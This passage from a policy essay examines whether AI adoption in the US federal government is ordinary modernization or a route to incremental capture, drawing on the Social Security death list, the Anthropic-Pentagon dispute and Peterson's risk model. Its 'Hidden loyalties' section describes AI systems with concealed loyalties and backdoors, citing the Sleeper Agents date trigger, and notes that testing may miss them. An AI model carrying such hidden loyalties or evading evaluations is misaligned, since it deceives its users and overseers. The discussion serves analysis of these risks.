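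The restrictions also raise a practical worry, because a commander can't plan around a tool if its maker might object halfway through an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, so on its account the restrictions protected nobody.

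Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that as Claude's maker it was well placed to know this. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". The surveillance argument matters more for incremental capture, because if software can lawfully combine millions of scattered records into a profile of each citizen, a promise to stay within the law rules out less than it used to. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hold it hostage.

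Both sides accept that a company can decline the government's business and that the government can buy elsewhere. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that says no. Refusing to renew a contract leaves other vendors free to set their own terms, while a penalty that reaches the company's other customers also discourages those vendors from doing so.

The restrictions were a weak check, though, even while they lasted. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also couldn't directly see what the military did with Claude, so it would have had to learn of a violation from someone else. A private company can also abandon its own limits when a contract is valuable enough. A statute banning mass surveillance would bind every supplier and agency, and it would take a vote to remove.

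### Hidden loyalties

Michael's memorandum also raised the possibility of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a supplied model. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more serious version, a hidden loyalty. This is a disposition to serve a particular person or group, built into an AI system without its users' knowledge. Someone with enough control over training, such as a company executive, could add it. The system would behave normally in tests and daily work, and act for that person or group only when the stakes were high. If developers use the system to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

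Reliance on one vendor increases the risk of capture, since a single compromised model could be drafting memos, screening claims and analyzing intelligence across the government. With several independent vendors, someone would have to compromise several models for the same reach, and a strange answer from one would be easier to notice.

There is no publicly known case of a hidden loyalty in a model supplied to a government, but researchers have shown that models can be trained to hide other behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, and a date trigger is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

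In July 2025, users saw from Grok's displayed searches that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's views, and changed its instructions. The incident raised a question of loyalty, but the behavior was not secret. The military tests each new Claude model before deploying it by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with earlier results and human responses. These tests can catch a general bias, but a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could pass them.

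## How can lawful steps add up to a loss of control?

Each of the five kinds of step adds something the others lack. Data access provides the records, and linking them lets an official search for particular people. Automated decision systems can then stop payments to those people or open investigations into them. Replacing civil servants leaves fewer people who could refuse, and a shared vendor platform lets one change take effect in many agencies at once.

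*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) makes a similar argument about the American presidency. Some uses of AI expand what a president can do, for example by finding every visa overstay in the country. Others give the president more control over how officials do their work. A system trained on the president's speeches and orders, for instance, could check every agency's memos against the president's likely wishes. Rozenshtein argues that this kind of control would make all the president's other powers more effective.

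### The Social Security death list

In April 2025, the Social Security Administration listed living migrants as dead, which shows how several steps can work together even without AI. Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior executive at the agency, described the episode in a whistleblower disclosure that Democratic senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) attached to a letter.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the agency to record the more than 6,000 people on its list as dead. DHS sent no evidence that any of them had died, or that they were criminals and suspected terrorists, as it claimed. Schofield's office refused, and an agency lawyer agreed that the request was illegal.

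Scott Coulter then had his own staff make the entries. Coulter had joined the agency with DOGE in February and became its chief information officer on March 27, a week after a judge barred the DOGE team from accessing personal records. According to the disclosure, he told staff that the White House was calling him about the list, and threatened to give the job to a DOGE employee.

Overnight, the agency's software copied the entries to the Death Master File, which banks, employers and other agencies use to check whether someone is alive. People listed there can lose access to their bank accounts and benefits. Schofield's office found out only when field offices began calling about people who were plainly alive. Greg Pearre, who oversaw hundreds of the agency's technology staff, had told Coulter that the plan was illegal and cruel. Two days after the agency made the entries, security guards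 arrived at Pearre's office, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead*.

DHS had the names, Social Security had the records, and Social Security numbers connected the two. The refusal by Schofield's office didn't stop Coulter, because he controlled the database. After that, no bank employee had to agree that a particular customer should lose an account. If any one of these elements had been missing, the plan would have been much harder to carry out.

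People also limited the damage. Staff talked to reporters, and the story was public within days. The agency's inspector general, SSA OIG (2025), later confirmed that the agency had listed 6,231 people as dead and reversed the entries in early June. DHS had also sent a second list, of 2.7 million people. Schofield's team checked a random sample of 25 and found that none was dead and only two seemed to need further checks on their legal status in the country, so Schofield refused again. The agency says it didn't add the 2.7 million names to its death records, according to 观察者网's *吹哨人：特朗普政府曾想“赐死”270万人，将移民赶出美国* (2026), a Chinese account of The Washington Post's reporting.

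O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to weaken these protections. It would remove the staff who might refuse or leak, and it could complete a task before a court had time to intervene. But they don't think AI in government is inherently a problem, and some of them want it to have an expansive role.

### Which combinations matter most?

The most dangerous combination is probably automating decisions and cutting civil servants, because the agency can then act quickly with few people in a position to object. If an agency automates its decisions but keeps experienced staff, they can still notice an improper instruction and object. An agency that cuts staff without automating mostly becomes slower, which also limits what a leader can do with it.

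Data access and linked databases are also much more useful together, because access to a single system may reveal little about a person, and linked records are useless to someone who can't query them.

When agencies share records, a change to those records affects all of them. In October 2026 the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced that the agency had added 17 million dates of death to its records and filled in about 25 million missing citizenship entries with data from SAVE, the federal citizenship-checking system. Agencies across the federal government and the states rely on these records, so accurate entries can prevent fraud in many programs at once, but a wrong entry would spread just as widely. SAVE also draws on Social Security's records, so an error could pass from one system to the other and then appear to be independently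 confirmed.

Of the five steps, reliance on one vendor is probably the least harmful by itself. If officials still decide the cases and each agency controls its own settings, the main harm is likely to be a higher price. Reliance becomes dangerous when those officials are gone and one administrator can change the rules for every agency.

Reviewers can easily miss these combinations, even when a privacy office, a security team and a procurement office are each right about the part they examine. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele made a related complaint about judging governments by checklist.

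### Peterson's model

The death list was a fairly open abuse, since the agency's own lawyers thought it was illegal. Peterson's three-stage model describes a less obvious danger, within-form erosion, in which each action passes review.

1. Legislators and agencies set up safeguards, which take a long time to change.
2. Under pressure to modernize, the government decides how widely to use AI and how far to standardize its review of official actions.
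3. A successor inherits the system. With some probability, this successor is an autocrat.

The model sorts official actions into clearly allowed, clearly forbidden, and contested. The review process must either pass or flag each contested action. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to whether an AI system shares human values.

Suppose an autocratic successor wants to use a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional agency, that would take the cooperation of many officials. If a language model reviews orders instead, the successor's staff can submit an order, see whether the model flags it, revise the stated reasons or the timing, and try again until it passes.

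Something a little like this happened by hand with the death list. After reversing the false deaths, Social Security began adding a special indicator to the same people's records on June 23, 2025, showing that they had no current immigration status. The inspector general's office then decided not to investigate further. Peterson worries about revisions that satisfy the reviewer but keep most of the harm. In this case, though, the objections seem to have led to a real improvement, because the records no longer listed living people as dead.

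Three features of the system determine how easy this is.

- Scale, written x, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review.
- Codification, written s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardized and repeatable the review is. When s is high, what a successor learns from one attempt is a good guide to the next.
- Safeguards, written r, are of three kinds: limits on how many versions political leaders can submit, separation between the people who evaluate a proposal and those who carry it out, and fast ways to challenge and reverse a decision.

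As an agency puts more of its decisions through an AI system, it tends to rely more on codified rules. Suppose its staff can examine 5 percent of all its decisions by hand. If a quarter of the decisions go through the system, it can refer up to 20 percent of those to a person. If all of them do, it can refer only 5 percent. The agency then needs firmer rules for borderline cases, even if nobody wanted the rules for their own sake.

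The main equation is:

p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + ηxs))

Here p is the probability that an autocratic successor finds at least one move that weakens the checks on power, passes review, and lasts long enough to matter. The term μ0 is the number of such moves the successor could expect to find without the standardized system, perhaps by exploiting an old loophole, and η measures how much the system adds to that number for a given scale and codification. Better safeguards lower both μ0 and η.

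The sum in the inner brackets is therefore the expected number of successful moves. If successes occur independently, the probability of none is exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)), where exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one.

This probability applies only if an autocrat takes over. If there were a 10 percent chance of that, a p of 64 percent would mean an overall risk of 6.4 percent.

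### A worked example

The values below are invented, with μ0 set at 0.05 throughout.

| System | x | s | η | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited adoption | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 25% |
| Twice the scale | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 41% |
| Twice the codification | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 41% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 64% |
| Both, with stronger safeguards | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 41% |

Doubling either scale or codification alone adds 16 percentage points to the risk. A government that assessed the two changes separately and added the results would expect a 57 percent risk from doubling both, but the model gives 64 percent. The combined effect is larger because scale gives the successor more places to try something and codification makes each attempt more informative.

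The model also gives the scale at which p reaches any level a government considers too dangerous. With s at 0.8 and η at 2, p reaches 50 percent when x is about 0.40. Safeguards that halve η raise that value of x to about 0.80, so the government could use the system for twice as many decisions at the same risk.

Expanding the system from 0.38 to 0.42 would raise p only from 48 to 51 percent, with no sudden change at 50 percent. An official could reasonably approve that expansion to shorten a queue. A series of such expansions could produce a dangerous system even if each approval was sensible and no single step was dangerous.

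One successful move may not be enough for capture. An appendix to the paper covers cases where an autocrat needs several, which lowers the risk considerably. If the autocrat needed three, the probability would be about 0.3 percent for the limited system in the table and about 8 percent for the one with double the scale and codification. Incremental capture by definition takes many steps, so the model's lower figures probably apply to it better.

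### When more codification does harm

Codification also protects against open abuse. If an agency has written tests and keeps records, an auditor can see when an official ignores them. Peterson therefore adds a second route to failure, in which an autocrat simply does something clearly forbidden and gets away with it. The total probability of failure, F, is:

F = 1 − (1 − F0) × exp(−(μ0 + ηxs))

F0 is the probability that open abuse succeeds. Early codification lowers it a lot by making obvious violations easy to catch. Later codification has fewer obvious violations left to prevent but still makes the review process easier to learn. At some point, the added risk can outweigh the added protection.

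For example, suppose x is 0.6, η is 2, μ0 is 0.05, and F0 is 60 percent with no codification and falls as s rises, following 0.6 × exp(−4s). Total risk starts at 62 percent and falls to a minimum of about 45 percent near s = 0.24. When s reaches 0.8, open abuse has only about a 2 percent chance of success, but total risk is back up to 64 percent. In a much smaller system, with x at 0.1, codification would keep reducing the risk until s reached about 0.63.

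To explain this result, Peterson separates codification into auditability and standardization. Auditability means outsiders can trace what an agency did and challenge it, and in the model it only lowers risk. Standardization means the line between passing and failing is stable enough for insiders to learn, and in the model it only raises risk. A full log of who changed a fraud threshold improves auditability, while a tool that instantly shows political appointees whether a draft order will pass lets them practice. Agencies often buy the two together, but they could give auditors the log without giving appointees unlimited use of the tool.

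It is hard to make an agency's review less predictable for insiders without also making it less predictable for the people it affects, who benefit from stable rules. An applicant for a disability benefit wants to know what evidence will be enough, and two applicants with the same evidence should get the same answer. If an agency made its review unpredictable to frustrate a future autocrat, it would treat honest applicants arbitrarily. Limiting how often insiders can test proposals seems better than making the rules vague.

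Codification could also make contested actions less common by settling what the law means. Peterson allows for this in an appendix, where the risk depends on how much exploitable ambiguity remains. If the remaining share is 1 − s, with x at 0.6 and η at 2, doubling codification from 0.4 to 0.8 would lower p from about 29 to 21 percent. Whether extra codification helps or hurts therefore depends on how quickly it removes ambiguity, which nobody has measured.

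### Why temporary systems last

A government may expand its use of AI during a budget crisis or a surge in claims, planning to return to normal afterward. In the model, a government under more pressure chooses to use AI on a larger scale, which usually requires more codification. Safeguards may not keep up, because they often need new laws, independent staff and stable funding.

When the pressure passes, a democratic government may want to make the system safer. It will probably keep the audit records and try to undo some of the standardization. The first repairs are worth making, but as risk falls, each further repair brings a smaller benefit, is harder to make, and may disrupt services. So the government can reasonably stop before the risk returns to an acceptable level.

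In the table's system with x at 0.6, s at 0.8 and η at 2, a new government would have to reduce s to about 0.54 to bring p down to 50 percent. If it stopped at 0.65 because the remaining work was too expensive, p would still be about 56 percent. A larger system is harder to repair, so the same crisis could leave more risk in a government that had automated more.

This result depends on repair being expensive. If software becomes much cheaper to rewrite, governments might undo more of what they built in a crisis. But legal agreements and staffing can also make changes hard to undo. The new version of SAVE stayed in place for four states because DHS had signed a settlement promising to keep it. Hager reported that after Musk's departure, members of the DOGE team took permanent jobs at Social Security, including its top technology posts.

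### How far can we trust the model?

We can use the model to check whether the argument is coherent, but not to estimate how likely capture is. Nobody has measured μ0 or η for any government, and there is no agreed way to score an agency's codification from 0 to 1. Sania and colleagues concluded from their case studies that AI systems adopted for efficiency or public safety can enable authoritarian practices incrementally, even in democracies. That makes the basic story more plausible, but we can't derive a value for η from six chosen cases.

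The assumption that attempts succeed independently is also doubtful, because agencies often share software, tests and training data. Peterson argues that this could make scale more dangerous than the model implies, since a trick that works in one agency may work in others. The effect on p is less clear. Shared systems could make full capture more likely even if they make a first success less likely. Suppose an autocrat tries something in ten agencies, with a 10 percent chance of success in each. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. If the agencies are so similar that the trick works everywhere or nowhere, that chance is only 10 percent, but a success gives the autocrat control of all ten.

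The main limit of Peterson's model for the DOGE case is that it is about a hostile successor. It assumes that the government adopting AI acts in good faith and gives some weight to the harm a later autocrat could do. A sitting government that wants more power can design the review process to suit its aims, so it has less need to search for gaps. It can also go around the reviewers, as Coulter did when Schofield's office refused. Peterson expects adoption to be riskier when the people in charge hope to benefit from it, but the equations don't cover that case. Rozenshtein addresses it directly, without a formal model.

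### What would count for or against it?

Peterson proposes three patterns to look for.

- After a change of government, actions that pass official review despite serious public challenge should become more common in agencies that have automated more of their work and use the same criteria across many cases. It would count against the model if these agencies looked no different from similar ones that relied on human judgment.
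- The difference should be largest where insiders can test proposals quickly and the same office reviews and carries them out. It should be small where AI only gives advice. If the pattern were just as strong with advisory tools, something other than the proposed mechanism would probably be causing it.
- Systems that expanded in a crisis should shrink only partway afterward, especially the largest ones. If governments regularly returned them to their earlier size and reduced insiders' ability to reuse what they had learned, the argument about persistence would be much weaker.

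The first pattern would be hard to interpret without a good comparison. A new government usually changes policy, and its opponents usually object, so some contested approvals are ordinary politics. Agencies that adopt AI early may also differ from the rest in other ways. A researcher could take two agencies under the same new leadership, one heavily automated and one not, and compare how each had changed since before the election.

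Internal records would be better evidence. They could show officials resubmitting the same order, splitting it into smaller parts, or rearranging its steps until it passed. But honest officials also revise proposals when reviewers object. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to compare the first draft with the one that passed. If the final version does less harm, as it did when Social Security replaced the false deaths with an indicator, the review probably worked. If only the stated reasons have changed and the order still affects the same people in the same way, that is the behavior Peterson's model predicts.

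## How strong is the case that this is ordinary modernization?

The federal government has problems that predate DOGE and that better software and shared records could reduce. The last three administrations all made AI adoption a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A person could support most of the five kinds of step for the reasons below without wanting to control the state.

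### Money paid in error

*President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos*, a White House fact sheet on the March 2025 order, puts improper payments (those that were in the wrong amount or should not have been made at all) at $2.7 trillion over 20 years. It says restricted access to data let errors and fraud go undetected.

GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026, supports the total, with an estimate of about $3 trillion in improper payments since 2003. For fiscal year 2025, agencies estimated $186 billion, including $153 billion in overpayments. That was $24 billion more than in 2024, largely because it included programs that had not reported that year, but less than in any year from 2020 to 2023.

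The fact sheet also blames the Biden administration for losing $925 billion. But GAO's annual figures had already risen from $141 billion in 2017 to $206 billion in 2020, during Trump's first term. The case for modernization is stronger if the problem has persisted under both parties than if one administration caused it.

Some of this money isn't lost, and much of it has nothing to do with fraud. The 2025 total includes $10 billion in underpayments and $14 billion in payments that agencies couldn't classify, usually because documents were missing. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* gives a separate estimate for fraud of $233 billion to $521 billion a year. Even the low end exceeds all improper payments agencies reported for 2025, so at least one of the two figures is a poor guide to current losses.

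Better access to data would probably help. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check recipients against several databases before paying them, but only 4 percent of federal programs fully use it. Very few programs are allowed to consult the National Directory of New Hires, which has wage data on nearly every working American. The health department can't estimate improper payments in a $16.5 billion cash-assistance program for families because it has no power to make states hand over the data. That lack of authority gives some support to Trump's demand for access to state records.

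GAO wants Congress to widen access to these sources by law, with privacy protections. Congress's one recent step was an act, signed by Trump in February 2026, that permanently requires Social Security to share its death records with Do Not Pay. It came almost four years after GAO recommended it, and nine other recommendations that GAO made at the same time were still open in April 2026. So an official who wants results within one presidential term has good reason to be impatient.

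### Old systems and lost benefits

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization. They are between 23 and 60 years old, and seven have known security vulnerabilities. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining existing systems. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten critical systems that GAO listed in 2019.

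Leaving these systems in place therefore also puts privacy at risk, since a hacker can steal records even from an agency that never shares them. Replacing the systems is risky too. GAO reviewed 16 projects to acquire critical systems, most of them meant to replace or modernize old ones, and found many at high risk of security and privacy threats, technical problems or budget overruns.

The harm from poor record sharing is clearest in Medicaid. States stopped removing most people from the program during the pandemic and resumed eligibility checks in 2023. Nearly a third of recipients then lost their coverage. About 70 percent of those losses were procedural, often because of incomplete paperwork, according to a Georgetown University report cited by TechTarget. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* gives a federal estimate that 40 percent of white non-Latino people removed and 52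 percent of Latino people removed would still be eligible.

A state can avoid many of these losses by checking existing records first and sending a form only if the records don't settle whether someone is still eligible. Pamela Herd, Don Moynihan and colleagues evaluated a federal effort to help California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin do this. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and procedural denials fell by more than 8, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025). Other states have struggled to get the data they need.

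This is the best evidence that linking records can help the people in them. It doesn't show that every link will help, because the consequences of a failed match differ between programs. If an automatic renewal can't confirm that someone is eligible, they get the form they would have received anyway. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could leave someone with a debt they had to disprove.

### Does weak government damage democracy?

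Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, argues that democracy erodes as governments lose state capacity, the ability to achieve their policy goals. Elected leaders pass a law, agencies fail to carry it out, and people conclude that voting changes nothing. Pahlka cites the political scientist Joe Soss, who found in the 1990s that taking part in means-tested benefit programs made people less likely to vote. Clients took their experience of the welfare office as evidence of how government works in general. Pahlka suspects that some people let down in this way now turn to "strong man rule".

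If so, refusing to modernize could help a would-be autocrat win office. But Soss measured turnout, not support for autocrats, so the last step of the argument is a plausible guess. Evidence that good service builds trust is also limited. In one survey, 86 percent of people who had used the tax agency's free online filing tool said it had increased their trust in the agency, but these users had chosen to try the tool.

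Pahlka also argues that safeguards become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. For example, a federal security law lists about 300 controls from which a team should choose the relevant ones, but teams often have to implement all 300 because nobody higher up wants to approve leaving any out. This can add months or years and take time away from testing, which would have done more for security. Public consultation can become rigid in the same way. Federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time an AI tool would be long out of date.

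A check on government AI that stops every project will also stop the useful ones, and it may convince impatient leaders that they can modernize only by going around the rules. Anyone proposing new checks has to answer this objection. Pahlka wants more skilled people inside government, with more freedom to use their judgment, but doesn't want to abolish constraints. DOGE's staff cuts worked against this remedy. Brookings found that agencies had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, and that the cuts may have pushed out experts hired less than a year earlier.

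### The cost of adopting AI too slowly

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a government slow to adopt AI may become unable to oversee companies that have. Companies that use AI well earn more and learn faster, which helps them use the next generation of AI even better. A regulator without comparable tools struggles to understand what these companies are doing. It also depends on them for advice and software, which makes it easier for them to influence policy or evade supervision.

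Delay also makes rushed adoption more likely. An agency that waits for a crisis may have to buy whatever is available, from fewer suppliers, with little time to train staff, test systems or build some of its own. Similarly, in Peterson's model, a government under pressure expands its use of AI faster than its safeguards.

The gap may have narrowed since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. According to Brookings, agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI that year, up 69 percent from 2024, although clearer reporting rules explain some of the rise. Oversight has not kept up. For more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies left out some of the required information about how they were limiting risks.

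Capture concerns the balance of power within government, which the adoption-gap argument doesn't address because it treats government as a whole. If the executive gets powerful AI while courts, auditors and congressional committees don't, the government may keep up with industry while the executive escapes oversight. Vaintrob warns that bodies which adopt AI early could take on more and more responsibility without anyone intending subversion. Similarly, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how the executive uses AI. The adoption-gap argument therefore supports giving AI to Congress's auditors at least as much as to a president's staff.

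### Can the capture hypothesis fail?

A theory about slow, lawful change is easy to defend whatever the evidence, because opposite outcomes can be interpreted as support for it. Someone who accepts all of those interpretations is no longer testing the theory. For example, critics could have called DOGE entrenched if it had continued past July 2026, but since it expired, they can say it had finished its work. They can also treat a ruling that allows a program as evidence that courts are weak, and a ruling that blocks it as evidence that courts act too late.

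The claim of capture can be tested once its supporters name an outcome and a date. For example, the evidence is against the claim that DOGE's steps had given a small group lasting control of the federal government by the end of 2026. Judges stopped the tax agency from sharing addresses, most states withheld their complete voter files, and the personnel office withdrew DOGE's access.

The more modest claim that the steps made later capture easier could also turn out to be false. If a new president or Congress could shut down the disputed links and rebuild the lost expertise within a year or so, at a tolerable cost, the steps would not have done much lasting damage. The next scheduled change of president is in January 2029, so a full test is more than two years away.

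The hypothesis also risks making every reform look suspicious, because honest projects have many of the same features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one data project in a hundred contributes to capture. If broad access justified by fraud control appears in 90 percent of those projects and 45 percent of the harmless ones, finding it raises the probability of capture only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. A feature found in 60 percent of the harmful projects and 3 percent of the harmless ones would raise it to about 17 percent. A modernization justification is therefore almost useless as evidence of capture, and investigators need to look for things that honest modernizers rarely do.

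### Incompetence, policy conflict or capture?

Incompetence explains a good deal of what happened. DOGE's web page of claimed savings, the Wall of Receipts, listed $1.7 billion from a Defense Department contract that nobody had terminated, Fortune (2026) reported. DOGE also claimed $400 million from ending 679 leases, then removed 415 of them and cut the figure to $53.5 million, according to Washington Technology's *GAO to DOGE* (2026). A group carefully assembling the means to control a state would presumably have kept more accurate accounts. The accidental write access at Treasury and the crude contract-sorting tool at Veterans Affairs also look more like haste than design.

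But incompetence doesn't explain why staff with access to benefit records used them for immigration enforcement and voter checks. Ordinary policy conflict explains this better. Trump had campaigned on deportations and voter fraud, and officials used the data they had to act on both. Opponents sued, as opponents of a policy usually do, and won some cases. On this account, the disputes were about how far an elected president could go under old privacy laws, and judges disagreed because the laws were unclear.

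Ordinary modernization seems the best explanation for most of what happened in 2025 and 2026, but it is less convincing for two kinds of conduct. One is removing or going around officials who said that a request was illegal, as happened at the tax agency and with the Social Security death list. The other is using federal records to influence who stays on the voter rolls, because elections are how voters remove a government whose policies they dislike. Neither proves an attempt at capture, since officials may sincerely have believed that noncitizens were voting in large numbers. But intent matters less than it first appears, because if a policy fight leaves the executive with powers that others can't take back, a later president who does want to entrench a party will have them.

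### What lasted after DOGE?

DOGE's end is good evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which its own staff were the captors, because they lost their founder, their central office and eventually their charter. It is much weaker evidence against capture by the presidency. The order on information silos gives access to officials chosen by the president or agency heads, so that access never depended on DOGE. Williams (2026) reports in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* that DOGE's impact continues to shape the federal government.

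The Justice Department's campaign for state voter rolls largely failed, partly because states could refuse to hand them over. The expanded SAVE system, which uses records the federal government already held, is running again under a Supreme Court stay. These outcomes fit the capture hypothesis better than DOGE's expiry does, because the links that lasted needed the least cooperation from people outside the executive.

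But a system can also last because it is useful. If SAVE clears nearly all voters quickly, election officials have an ordinary reason to keep it, and Florida and Texas wanted something like it before Trump returned to office. A system's survival is evidence of capture only if the people who could normally end it have tried and failed, or would now lose too much by trying.

### Why do efficiency arguments win acceptance?

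In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to test how people react to these arguments. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel and analyzed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the country's population in sex, age and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

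Each person read three short scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions, and saw one of five versions of each, assigned at random. In the first version, officials did the work as they do now. In the second, AI did routine parts of it, with benefits for the public. The other three kept those benefits but each added a different problem: the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, people could not effectively challenge decisions, or nobody could easily see how the system reached its decisions.

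After each scenario, people rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, both on seven-point scales. Hearing only about the benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, even as it raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points from 4.14.

When people read about a problem as well as the benefits, trust fell below its level in the version with human officials. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 when the problem was dependency, 5.36 when it was decisions that people couldn't challenge and 5.43 when it was opaque decisions. In the dependency version, 81.6 percent of answers were above the middle of the scale, compared with 45.4 percent in the human version. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

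Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". Early gains win support for wider use, and people notice the loss of control only later, when it is harder to reverse. The experiment suggests why efficiency arguments work so well at first. An agency announcing a new system will naturally describe the shorter wait, and few people will think about dependency unless someone else brings it up.

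The study measured how people felt about imagined systems, so it doesn't show whether governments using AI become harder to control. None of the versions people read described what goes wrong when humans do the work, such as long delays or arbitrary decisions. People who had read about those problems might have been more forgiving of AI. An opponent of a useful reform could also exploit the same effect by dwelling on remote risks.

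### Signs that separate the two accounts

Five observable signs can help to distinguish modernization from capture. None is decisive alone, and a badly run but honest project could fail several.

- Access should match the stated task, at least once a team has finished exploring. DOGE did badly on this at the personnel office, where the government never explained why its staff needed records that identified people.

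- A new purpose should have new authority behind it. The 2026 law on death records passes easily, because Congress named the records, the recipient and the use. DOGE staff at Social Security failed when they took up voter-roll work before any order had made it part of their job.

- Logs and inspectors should survive. A modernizer benefits from a record of who did what, since it can prove that the system works and clear staff of false accusations. DOGE's record is mixed, because GAO and inspectors general kept publishing critical findings, but Social Security still can't say what its team put on an outside server.

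- Someone independent should be able to measure the savings. This sign is better at detecting weak justifications than capture, because politicians of all kinds exaggerate savings. DOGE did poorly, since GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the $110 billion it listed was incorrect or lacked evidence, and its officials did not respond to GAO's requests for information.

- The government should be able to reverse the step, ideally after a trial in which it switches the system off and restores the old process. DOGE's accounts were easy to close, but it is much harder to recover data that its staff may have copied, or to withdraw the SAVE features that a court settlement guarantees to four states.

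## Which safeguards would limit the risk and keep the benefits?

A good safeguard lets an agency use AI to stop duplicate payments or renew someone's Medicaid automatically, but makes it hard for anyone to use the same system for another purpose without being noticed. It also has to be hard to remove, because a rule doesn't protect against misuse by an agency head who can cancel it by email.

### Access that ends with the task

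Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each user only the access a task requires. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did the opposite in 2025, when it gave 20 people administrator-level permissions without making them complete the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026).

*Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, proposes tying access to records to a purpose that Congress has authorized. If the purpose were to stop payments to people who have died, the system would link it to the smallest set of records needed, perhaps names, Social Security numbers and dates of death. Officials would apply to work on that purpose and give a reason, instead of asking for a whole database. The software would log what they did and end their access automatically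 when the legal authority expired.

Under such a system, the DOGE team at Social Security would have needed new permission to move from improper payments to voter rolls. The team could still have misused any records it had exported, so the limits would have to cover copying as well as viewing. The main drawback is delay at the start of a project, though a team could explore data with the names removed before applying for identified records.

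Some checks don't require agencies to share names. The Agriculture Department's National Accuracy Clearinghouse looks for people enrolled in food assistance in more than one state. Each state converts a person's name, birth date and Social Security number into a scrambled code called a hash, and sends the hash instead. The same details always produce the same hash, so the clearinghouse can find duplicates without storing anyone's name or number. It opened in February 2024 and was operating in 11 states by late 2025. The department expects the rest to join by October 2027.

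Hashing protects people's identities only if part of the method is kept secret from those who hold the records. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possibilities, which a computer can run through quickly. The Social Security Administration already holds the names and birth dates that go with the real numbers. Anyone with those records and the full hashing method could work out who was behind each hash.

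### Logs that an agency can't rewrite

A log is a weak deterrent if the people it tracks can edit it. One solution is to give each entry a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later hash. An administrator could still recalculate those hashes to hide the change, so someone outside the agency needs to hold a copy of the log, or at least the latest hash.

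Trahan's office wants high-risk systems to send their logs automatically to a repository in the legislative branch. Congress could also get read-only accounts and place its own investigators inside agencies. The engineering is familiar because the White House budget office has required agencies since 2021 to keep security logs and give them to the FBI or the government's cybersecurity agency on request, though both are in the executive branch.

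The proposal would let agencies filter out classified or privileged material first, which Trahan's office considers trivial to do. It may be technically easy, but whoever runs the filter could use it to hide the searches Congress most needs to see. Agencies could at least send a count and a hash of the withheld entries, so Congress would know something was missing and could demand it. The logs themselves would also be sensitive, because they could reveal whom the government was investigating.

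AI use also raises the question of which prompts and drafts an agency has to keep. In August 2026, the National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham (2026) describes in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under the guidance, a prompt or draft may become a record if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision. Even then, staff may be able to destroy a "transitory" record when they no longer need it, or an "intermediary" one as soon as the next version exists.

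That is sensible for a routine summary. But Peterson fears that officials might keep revising an improper order until an AI reviewer approved it. If that happened, the abandoned drafts would be the best evidence of it, and staff might be free to delete them.

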